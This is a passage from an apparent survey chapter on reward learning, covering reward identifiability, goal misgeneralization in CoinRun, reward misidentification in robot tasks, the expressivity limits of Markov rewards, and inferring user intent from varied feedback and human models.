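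The ambiguity between the four rewards is harmless if g is the best policy on the old maps, but the cliff reward makes it harmful if g is the best policy on the new map, even though the data haven't changed. The doubled and shaped rewards are harmless in both cases, so an agent can learn the task well enough without identifying the exact reward function.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the field's history. Many researchers ignored partial identifiability without trouble because every reward that fit their data served their purpose equally well. It became a problem when people tried to use a learned reward in a new environment.

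### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions cannot be told apart using each of the main kinds of feedback. They assume unlimited data, a finite environment and a correct human model, so their results are upper limits on what an agent can learn from that feedback.

If the person always acts optimally, demonstrations determine only which actions are best in each state. Any reward function with the same best actions fits. The agent also learns very little about places the person never goes, only that the rewards there aren't so high that the person should have gone there instead.

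A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their reward than one who always chooses the best action. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × A), where A measures how good the action is compared with the best one and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If climbing is worth 1 point more than turning back and β is 1, the person climbs e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as often as they turn back. Doubling the reward would raise that ratio to e² ≈ 7.4. The frequency of mistakes therefore rules out the doubled reward, but only if the agent knows β, because doubling the reward and halving β would produce the same behavior. The frequency of mistakes doesn't rule out the shaped reward, because shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves A unchanged.

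Comparisons can determine still more. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares trajectories, meaning complete runs, and who errs more often when two runs are close in value. These comparisons also rule out the doubled reward. They rule out potential shaping too, unless the potential is the same in every starting state, because comparing runs from different starting states would reveal any difference. They don't determine the reward for anything that can't happen in a run.

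On the old maps, the cliff reward gives exactly the same points as the plain reward for everything that can happen, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of whole runs can distinguish the two.

In principle, comparisons of short clips can tell these rewards apart. If a clip may start anywhere and last for a single step, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward for every possible step. Suppose a person compares a clip of the agent walking from the valley to the slope with one of it standing still in the valley. Under the plain reward, both clips are worth nothing, and the person should choose at random. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 2.5 and −0.2, and the person should prefer the walk by about 15 to 1. A real person might prefer the walk even under the plain reward because it looks like progress, which would be an error in the human model. Someone could also stage a clip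 in which the agent arrives at the cliff with empty buckets, and a single comparison would then count against the cliff reward. But in practice, as in the backflip experiment, the clips usually come from the agent's own behaviour, and on the old maps the agent would never arrive at the cliff with empty buckets.

A person who never makes a mistake is less informative here, because their comparisons give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose they rank a grand waterfall above a small one, and a small one above none. The values could be 3, 1 and 0, or 1.5, 1 and 0. If the agent must choose between a certain small waterfall, worth 1, and an even chance of a grand one or nothing, the gamble is worth 1.5 under the first set of values and 0.75 under the second, so the comparisons don't determine which the agent should choose. Skalse and colleagues prove that asking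 the person to compare gambles settles this, leaving only the overall scale and some reward shaping undetermined.

They conclude that most of these kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, with error-free comparisons as the main exception. Moving to a new environment is much riskier, even when it contains no unfamiliar places. For example, water poured on a ledge might run over the edge half the time and soak into the ground the other half. Demonstrations can at most reveal that pouring there is worth 5 points on average. That could mean 10 for a waterfall and 0 for wet ground, or the reverse. On a map where the water always runs over the edge, the agent should pour under the first reward but not under the second.

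Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen to any degree. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward learned from demonstrations could give that action any value. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears. Real learning algorithms also have biases, such as favouring simple explanations, and usually won't learn the most perverse reward that fits, but then the user is relying on those biases for protection rather than on the feedback.

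### Watching one person in several environments

A natural remedy is to observe the same person in another environment. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) examine how much this could help with inferring a reward function from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). They also assume that the person chooses better actions more often, but not always.

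In an environment with n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The person's policy supplies only n × (k − 1), since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free. With 100 places and 5 actions, the agent has to find 500 numbers, observes 400, and can set 100 however it likes. The free numbers are the values v(s), which measure how much reward the person expects from each state onwards. For any choice of v, the reward

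R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

explains the policy π perfectly, where λ sets how random the person's choices are. The difficulty is that behaviour mixes the reward for a step with the rewards expected later. Someone who walks up a slope may enjoy climbing, or may want something at the top.

If the slope leads nowhere in a second environment and the person still climbs it, the second explanation looks unlikely. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations still have a solution, but small errors in estimating the person's policy turn into large errors in the reward. Observing two people with the same reward but different patience can also work, because an impatient person cares less about what is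 at the top.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. In representational ambiguity, the candidate rewards are different ways to write down the same preferences, as with the doubled and shaped rewards. In experimental ambiguity, the candidates would lead to different behaviour in some environment that the agent hasn't observed, as with the cliff reward. Only experimental ambiguity is worth spending people's time to resolve.

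*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how quickly an agent could remove ambiguity about a person's reward by choosing the environments itself. The paper divides the reward into a known part for the current task, such as parking a car, and a hidden part that the person brings to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The hidden part assigns each state a number between −1 and 1. The person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0, and the agent adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays when the bonus is 0, the hidden number is at least 0. If the person then leaves when the bonus is −0.5, it is at most 0.5. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds narrow it from a width of 2 to about 0.002, and the agent can search all the states at the same time.

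Few users would put up with ten rounds of artificial choices, although the same logic can help an agent choose a clarifying question. Amin and colleagues also analyse a more realistic arrangement, in which the agent takes tasks as they come and proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate rewards, acts on the one at the centre, and discards about half of the set after each correction. It needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections in total, where d is the number of values to learn.

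This limits the agent's mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it ever identifies the reward. If every task is the same, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more, which works until a different task arrives. So a long run without corrections is weak evidence that an agent knows what its user wants. The limit also covers only the mistakes that the person notices. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall nobody notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is hard to accept in the case of Alice's diamond necklace, because she would be satisfied only until the rent was due.

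### The coin at the end of the level

These theorems hold even with unlimited data. In practice data are limited, and features that are generally unrelated can appear together in every example. The best-known demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

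The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward function was correct, but the coin was at the end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Training on another 100,000 levels like these would not have distinguished the two goals.

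An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a raw score that looks like partial success can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better dodging.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the location helped less in a maze experiment, where the agent had to find cheese that was at first always in the upper right corner. When the researchers enlarged the area where the cheese could be, the agent kept using location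 as a guide until the area was quite large.

The CoinRun agent may also have had more than one wrong goal. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

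In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't even clear that the agent was wrong, because the designer might have cared about the colour or the shape, and nothing in training showed which.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formally explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the true goal and its substitute call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the substitute then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score can therefore end with that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is consistent with the good results from placing the coin randomly in 2%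 of levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by training the agent against an adversary that chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese scores poorly when the cheese is outside the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent follows the cheese. They prove that an agent that does well enough against an ideal adversary will be close to optimal on any mixture of levels. In their grid-world tests, current methods of this type were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though they sometimes still failed.

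The proof assumes that the true reward is available in the levels that separate the two goals. When an agent learns from people, obtaining that reward is the hard part. The adversary can produce a level where the cheese is not in the corner, but somebody still has to say whether the user wanted the agent to go for the cheese.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

When an agent learns its reward from people's comparisons, the same confusion can arise one stage earlier, in the reward itself. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task, so careless human judges can't explain the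 outcome. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, tested it on new ones, and then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

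The reward models were accurate, but the robots mostly failed. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing robot higher than the successful one, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. Tien and colleagues call this problem reward misidentification.

Nearly all the recorded feeding attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, where a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth also means a smaller distance. The reward model learned to reward the smaller signed difference, when it should have rewarded the smaller distance. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative, so the feeding robot got more reward for moving the spoon past the patient's mouth than for feeding them. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, partly because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings.

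The dataset was smaller than it sounds, because its 52,326 comparisons were all the possible pairs from 324 recordings. The test comparisons came from 60 more recordings made in the same way. If hardly any recording has the spoon behind the head, more comparisons of the same recordings add no information about that case, and a test set with the same gap can't reveal the problem. Skalse and colleagues' result for comparisons doesn't rule this problem out, because it assumes that the person compares every possible run, including the absurd ones.

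Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the reward model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Errors in the comparisons made the robots much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In one case, hiding the food particles from the feeding robot's reward model cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the particles.

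One way to correct a reward model is to show people what the robot has started doing and ask again, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons with 10 new runs each time, and the robots still performed poorly. This suggests that a few corrections may not undo what a reward model has learned from a large, lopsided dataset. But it is thin evidence against repeated feedback in general, since the experiment, which they describe as a preliminary exploration, tested one schedule and a small number of new runs per round. They also tried penalising the robot for straying from the recorded behaviour, which made performance worse.

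### Recent attempts to break the correlations

Language models have the same problem. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the fruit data, four items were fruits and one was not, so "choose whatever isn't a fruit" always gave the right answer. On other categories, a model trained on this data often did no better than guessing, which is right one time in five. The proposed method also used unlabelled examples from the new category, and learned the intended rule. This remedy takes little effort when the developer knows in advance where the agent will be used.

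Length and style are common distractions in reward models for chatbots, since longer answers may also tend to be better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating the features that determine the true reward from those that merely accompany it, and making the learned reward insensitive to the latter. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) has a similar aim and adds theoretical guarantees. But someone has to decide which features should affect the reward and which should not. Length is a distraction for most requests, but it is part of the intended task when a user asks for a short answer.

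Asking people for their reasons lets them decide which features the reward should depend on. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can fit all the choices using colour alone. Each choice carries at most one bit of information. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", that rules out colour as the reason for the choice.

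Their method turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents recordings, then splits each recording's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the person's choice and, in one version, the remainder to be equal for both recordings. In tests where the old correlations no longer held, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives, and agents trained with it performed up to twice as well on new tasks.

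This seems the most promising recent idea for task identification, because it adds information about the user's intention instead of relying on an assumption about which features matter. One sentence of explanation can replace many comparisons with differently coloured boxes, but only if it mentions the right feature. If the person who always chose the waterfall on the cliff said "because it looks dramatic", the agent might learn almost nothing about the empty buckets.

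### Tasks that no reward function can express

So far we have assumed that a correct reward function exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no Markov reward is correct. A Markov reward, the standard form in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, south or west, but no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

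Suppose, for example, that the user will accept a fence for the animal pen made of all oak or all birch, but not a mixture. The fence has two posts, and when the agent places the second, its state doesn't include which wood it used for the first. The user prefers oak–oak to oak–birch, which requires a higher reward for oak at the second post, but also prefers birch–birch to birch–oak, which requires a higher reward for birch there. No reward function can meet both requirements.

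This matters whenever a system converts feedback into a reward. The user's two comparisons are consistent, but the learner can't fit them both. If both appear equally often in its data, its best option at the second post is to score oak and birch the same, as though the user had no preference. This would look just like noise in the user's answers, so nothing would show that the reward function had failed.

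It is hard to say how common such tasks are. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. But random sets of policies probably don't much resemble the tasks people ask for. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines more recognisable tasks and finds limits on what Markovian rewards can express when the tasks involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what the agent could do as well as what it does.

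Including the first post in the state solves the fence problem, because the agent can then look back at it. The result is therefore compatible with the reward hypothesis, provided the state contains whatever the user cares about. Abel and colleagues point out that letting the reward depend on the entire history is a poor general solution, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning becomes impractical. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward in a finite environment, or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the acceptable behaviour, which an agent learning from feedback doesn't have.

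A result from Abel and colleagues complicates the advice to watch people in several environments. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem, under which two sufficiently different environments leave either one reward, up to a constant, or none. If no candidate reward fits a person's behaviour in both environments, the person may have been inconsistent or the human model may be wrong. The person may also want something definite that depends on things the agent has not been tracking.

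## Inferring the intended task from what people say and do

Real users give limited feedback, and it comes in several forms. Someone who wants a waterfall may say so, pour a little water to show what they mean, and pull the agent back when it wanders off. The agent has to combine all of this into one estimate of the task. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating every piece of feedback as a choice among the things the person could have done or said. The agent assumes that the better an option serves the person's goal, the more likely they are to choose it.

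### Feedback as a choice

To use this idea, the agent needs to know which options the person had, and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. A reward function can score a robot's path across a room, but it can't score a sentence or a shove. So the agent first works out which path the sentence or shove stands for, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding and write as ψ. The probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

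P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person had. If an option could stand for several paths, the agent uses their average reward. This is the Boltzmann model again, with β for how reliably the person chooses well. The agent uses this probability to update its prior, as it did with written rewards.

Jeon and colleagues give a reasonable justification for the formula. They show that if the agent knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula describes the person without assuming anything else about them.

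The off switch shows why the person's options matter. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it finish its planned path, but chose to make it stop partway and stand still. The robot can infer that the rest of its plan was probably worse than doing nothing, and can use this the next time it makes a similar plan.

### One choice and two human models

Suppose an agent in Minecraft assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four BASALT tasks being the one its user intends. It offers the user a water bucket or a fence, and the user takes the bucket. The table shows the value of each item for each task, the chance that a person with that task would take the bucket, and the agent's updated probability for each task.

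| Task | Value of bucket, fence | Chance of bucket (β = 1) | Updated probability (β = 1) | Chance of bucket (β = 3) | Updated probability (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Waterfall | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Animal pen | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| House | 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For the waterfall with β = 1, the chance of taking the bucket is e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. The four chances in that column add up to 1.77, so the waterfall's new probability is 0.88 / 1.77 ≈ 0.50.

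The agent draws different conclusions from the same action depending on β. With β = 1, it assigns the animal pen a 7% probability, because people who want a pen sometimes pick up the wrong item. With β = 3, that probability falls to about 0.2%, and an agent that acted on this would hardly consider the pen again. The cave remains plausible under both models because someone looking for a cave has no use for either item and might take the bucket anyway. Even if the user never made mistakes, the cave would keep a probability of one third.

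To guard against overconfidence, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their human model that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. With this assumption and β = 3, the animal pen would keep about 3% of the probability. This does little harm when the user did mean to take the bucket, and it makes a single mistake much easier to undo.

The agent can also be wrong about which options the user had. If the fence was hidden from the user behind a wall, they took the only item they could see, so the probability of each of the four tasks should stay at 0.25. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk, which is greatest for feedback like demonstrations, where the agent has to guess what else the person considered.

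### What each form of feedback reveals

The same formula covers very different kinds of feedback once the agent has settled on the options.

| Form | Options the person had | What the agent learns best | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have shown | The broad outline of the task | The time and skill to do the task |
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | Fine distinctions between known outcomes | A few seconds each, often hundreds of times |
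| Correction | Every push they could have given | What is wrong with the current plan | Watching, and stepping in at the right moment |
| Instruction | Everything else they could have said | Which things matter, and firm limits | A few seconds, if they think to mention it |
| State of the world | Every state they could have left it in | Limits and habits nobody mentions | Nothing extra |

Under this model, an instruction can mean more than its literal content. "Do not go into the water" permits every path that stays dry, including standing still. But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would usually have told it to stay put, so the robot can infer that they want it to go somewhere. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from the formula without any special rule.

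The state of the world is the easiest evidence to collect because the person has already produced it. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a spotless carpet, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. An agent that finds an untrampled wheat field in a busy village has a reason to stay on the path. But it learns very little from the field about whether its task is to build a pen or a house, since a villager who wanted either one would have spared the wheat. It can also mistake an accident for a preference, for example if the carpet is spotless only because it arrived that morning.

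Corrections can be ambiguous. When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture, and any of these changes could be the one they intended. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person move the laptop instead, so that the correction can only be about the laptop.

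They tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When given corrections to the arm, none of their models learned which object mattered, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both had stood. When given edits to the scene, one model learned roughly the right rule. Two others linked the rule to the laptop but made the robot avoid far too wide an area, and an older method failed. The researchers generated the feedback themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would find moving the furniture natural. Moving real furniture would also be slow, which is presumably one reason they use a virtual scene.

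A few words can settle the same question. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to specify which features matter and demonstrations to show how the person trades them off. For example, "Mind the wheat" names a feature, and a demonstrated route shows how far the person would detour to avoid it. This combination seems sensible because people can easily name what they care about but struggle to quantify how much it matters.

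### Combining forms and choosing between them

If each piece of feedback depends only on the person's goal, the agent can combine different forms of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of each piece given that goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can help. In its puzzle, a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and gives a robot an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. The person's steps so far suggest which gem they want, and therefore which key they mean.

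Their system gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and steps, 0.55 with words alone, and 0.31 with steps alone, barely above the 0.25 it started from. People who saw the same puzzles averaged 0.67. The researchers designed the 30 puzzles to include unclear instructions, which favours a system that combines evidence, but the pattern was similar in a simulated household (0.63, 0.37 and 0.25).

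They also identify an easy mistake in combining evidence, which is to count the robot's own behaviour. Their model assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the robot. If the robot has been standing still and treats this as evidence about that plan, it may conclude that the person wants something that needs no help. It should update only on what the person does.

*QuickLAP* (2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken remark and treats the remark as another uncertain observation of the reward. The correction is precise but affects many features at once, and the remark helps clarify which one the person meant.

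An agent that can ask for feedback also has to choose what form to ask for. Jeon and colleagues suggest the form with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. In their tests with simulated people in small grid worlds, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both gave more accurate rewards than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

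Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They had an idealised teacher give five pieces of feedback of each kind. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because one demonstration implies that the path shown is at least as good as every alternative, whereas a comparison covers only two paths. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, because they can rank any two paths, including bad ones that no good teacher would demonstrate.

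This ranking depends on what the agent asks about. In a grid with lava, emergency stops taught the agent more than comparisons of randomly chosen paths, although a stop normally reveals very little. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, so nearly every stop gave information about the lava, which mattered most, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Larian and colleagues' teacher also knows the true reward and never makes a mistake, so their results show how informative feedback could be rather than how informative people's feedback is.

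The most informative form of feedback may be one that the person doesn't want to give. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose among seven forms, from simple approval to tracking the person's gaze, while it learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The robot chooses based on how much it has learned from each form, how much effort the form requires and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for forms it has rarely tried. This is closer to what a home robot would need, but it still assumes that any answer is immediate and correct.

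The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence of what they want. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm or spoken to it shows that they thought stopping it was the better response. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a meta-choice, and an agent that considers only the content of the feedback misses it.

### How much information a task takes

How practical this is depends on how many tasks the agent has to tell apart. Choosing between two equally likely tasks takes one bit of information, and choosing among four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The user's choice between bucket and fence can provide at most one bit, and its expected information gain is only 0.27 bits if β is 1, or 0.63 bits if β is 3. The rest of that bit is lost because the user may make mistakes and because some tasks, such as finding a cave, don't favour either item.

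Open-ended environments can have vastly more than four tasks. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use a Minecraft building game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were equally likely, identifying one would take

log₂ 10⁴⁰⁰ = 400 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1,329 bits,

or at least 1,329 yes/no answers. At 0.27 bits each, it would take roughly 5,000. No user would put up with that to get a house built.

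An agent can hope to infer the goal only because some goals are more likely than others. A wall of 20 blocks, each of which could be any of ten types, would take 66 bits to describe if every arrangement were equally likely. If the agent knows that the wall is made of a single material, only ten possibilities remain, and 3.3 bits are enough. The goals in Laidlaw and colleagues' game come from a collection of houses, so the agent can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks.

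A strong prior makes it harder for the agent to infer what a user with unusual tastes wants. If the agent assigns a chequered wall a prior probability of one in a million, it needs about 20 bits of evidence to bring that up to even odds. If it assigns a probability of zero, no amount of feedback can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

People can also provide much more than one bit at a time. A player in that game has over 20,000 possible actions, so a single action could in principle carry about 14 bits, and around 95 actions could identify the goal. In practice each action carries far less, since most actions are impossible at any moment and many of the others are predictable. Words can be even more efficient. If the agent can see the neighboring house, "Make it like the house next door" specifies hundreds of blocks at once.

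Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated backflip with 900 comparisons, which they answered themselves. They could pick either clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. With four possible answers, each comparison gave at most two bits, so the whole set gave at most 1,800 bits and probably much less. That was too little to single out one reward function among all those their neural network could represent, but it was enough to train the backflip because a great many reward functions lead to the same one.

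The number of answers needed also depends on which rewards the agent considers. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that the same simulated robot learned to do two backflips in each jump from 300 comparisons. The two experiments used different methods, so the drop from 900 to 300 can't be attributed to the reward alone. In the 2023 experiment, the learned reward could depend on earlier moments, which matters when the task is to complete a certain number of rotations. An agent with a reward based only on the current moment failed to learn the double backflip. More answers would not have helped it, because none of the rewards it considered could track how many rotations the robot had completed.

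### A written reward as evidence about particular situations

The choice model also applies to written reward functions. It treats the designer as choosing among the reward functions they could have written, each represented by the behaviour it would produce in the environment they had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design, and their agent avoided lava that its designer had forgotten to mention.

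As with the lava, the agent learns nothing about things that were missing from the designer's tests, even if the designer assigned them a reward. For example, if the designer tested a cave-finding reward on a plain with no wheat, setting the reward for wheat to zero is no evidence that wheat doesn't matter, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour.

There is good reason to trust the reward where the designer tested it. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) points out that designers often write a reward, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

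The exact calculation is impractical because the formula's denominator covers every reward the designer might have written, and the agent would have to work out the behaviour each one leads to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The agent works out how it would behave under the written reward in the test environment, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. A higher β means the agent trusts the designer more.

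They also tested a case where the designer's reward relied on a misleading clue. Two sensors always agreed during design, but later one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. An agent that took the reward literally could head for the lava. The inverse reward design agent accounted for the fact that a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well during design, so it went to a target that both sensors confirmed.

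The method worked less well when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target, so the agent's map was wrong. More generally, the candidate rewards have to include something close to the true one. If the agent can only give points for amounts of red, green and blue, it probably can't represent a penalty for lava.

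Other feedback can also reduce uncertainty about a written reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate rewards. A written reward that works in two environments rules out many of them, but some of the rest would send the arm along bad paths in other environments. Adding one improved path and one comparison as feedback leaves only candidates that give the right path in all four environments they consider. This is only an illustration with simulated answers, but it shows a practical way to use a rough first attempt at a reward.

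### What people want and how well they plan

Everything so far relies on a model of the human, which the agent seemingly can't learn by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this the main objection to inferring goals from behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

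Consider a user who always takes the water bucket. At least four explanations fit:

- they want a waterfall and choose well;
- they want to avoid making a waterfall, and always choose the worst option for what they want;
- they want nothing in particular, and take buckets regardless;
- they want only to do whatever they are doing at each moment, and do it perfectly.

Watching the user in new environments helped with the ambiguities discussed earlier, but it doesn't help here because each explanation can be extended to match whatever the user does in any environment. The choice formula has the same problem. It depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a person with β = 1 who values the bucket at 2 behaves exactly like a person with β = −1 who values it at −2. An agent that accepted the second explanation would try to prevent waterfalls. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the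 agent does, some reward that fits the user's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't work here. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity can't distinguish the user who wants a waterfall from the one who dreads it.

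The two explanations without a sensible goal do even better. Any explanation has to reproduce the user's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and "they just do this" is hardly any longer than the description. A sensible account also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people want has to include how far off their offers were in each case.

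Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are about as short as any, but they argue, without proving, that the sensible one is longer. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but that wouldn't help much because they would already need to know which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the agent needs some assumptions about people that observation can't provide, which they call normative assumptions, but they don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. Quite modest assumptions are enough in the bucket example. One is that β is positive, meaning that people choose good options more often than bad ones, which rules out the user who dreads waterfalls. Another is that the only candidates are a cave, a waterfall, a pen and a house, which rules out wanting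 nothing and wanting whatever one is doing. People seem to make assumptions like these about one another all the time, since they often agree on when somebody has made a mistake.

An agent can ask users what they want, and a user who took the bucket by accident can say so. But asking works only if the agent assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Without that assumption, speech is just more behaviour to interpret, and "I want a waterfall" could come from someone who always says the opposite of what they mean. The assumption is fairly safe, and much easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, although people's reports about their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

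Another approach is to learn the planner within limits. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work that starts from a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic biases. The agent could also study people whose goals it already knows. If it watches a hundred players asked to build a pen, and thirty pick up a bucket first, it learns that picking up a bucket is weak evidence of a player's goal. This still assumes that the agent's user resembles those players.

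The objection is correct, but it applies to an agent that learns about people with no prior assumptions, and designers don't have to build one. It does show that every conclusion about what a user wants depends partly on assumptions the designers chose. Designers should know what they have assumed and check what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

### When the human model is wrong

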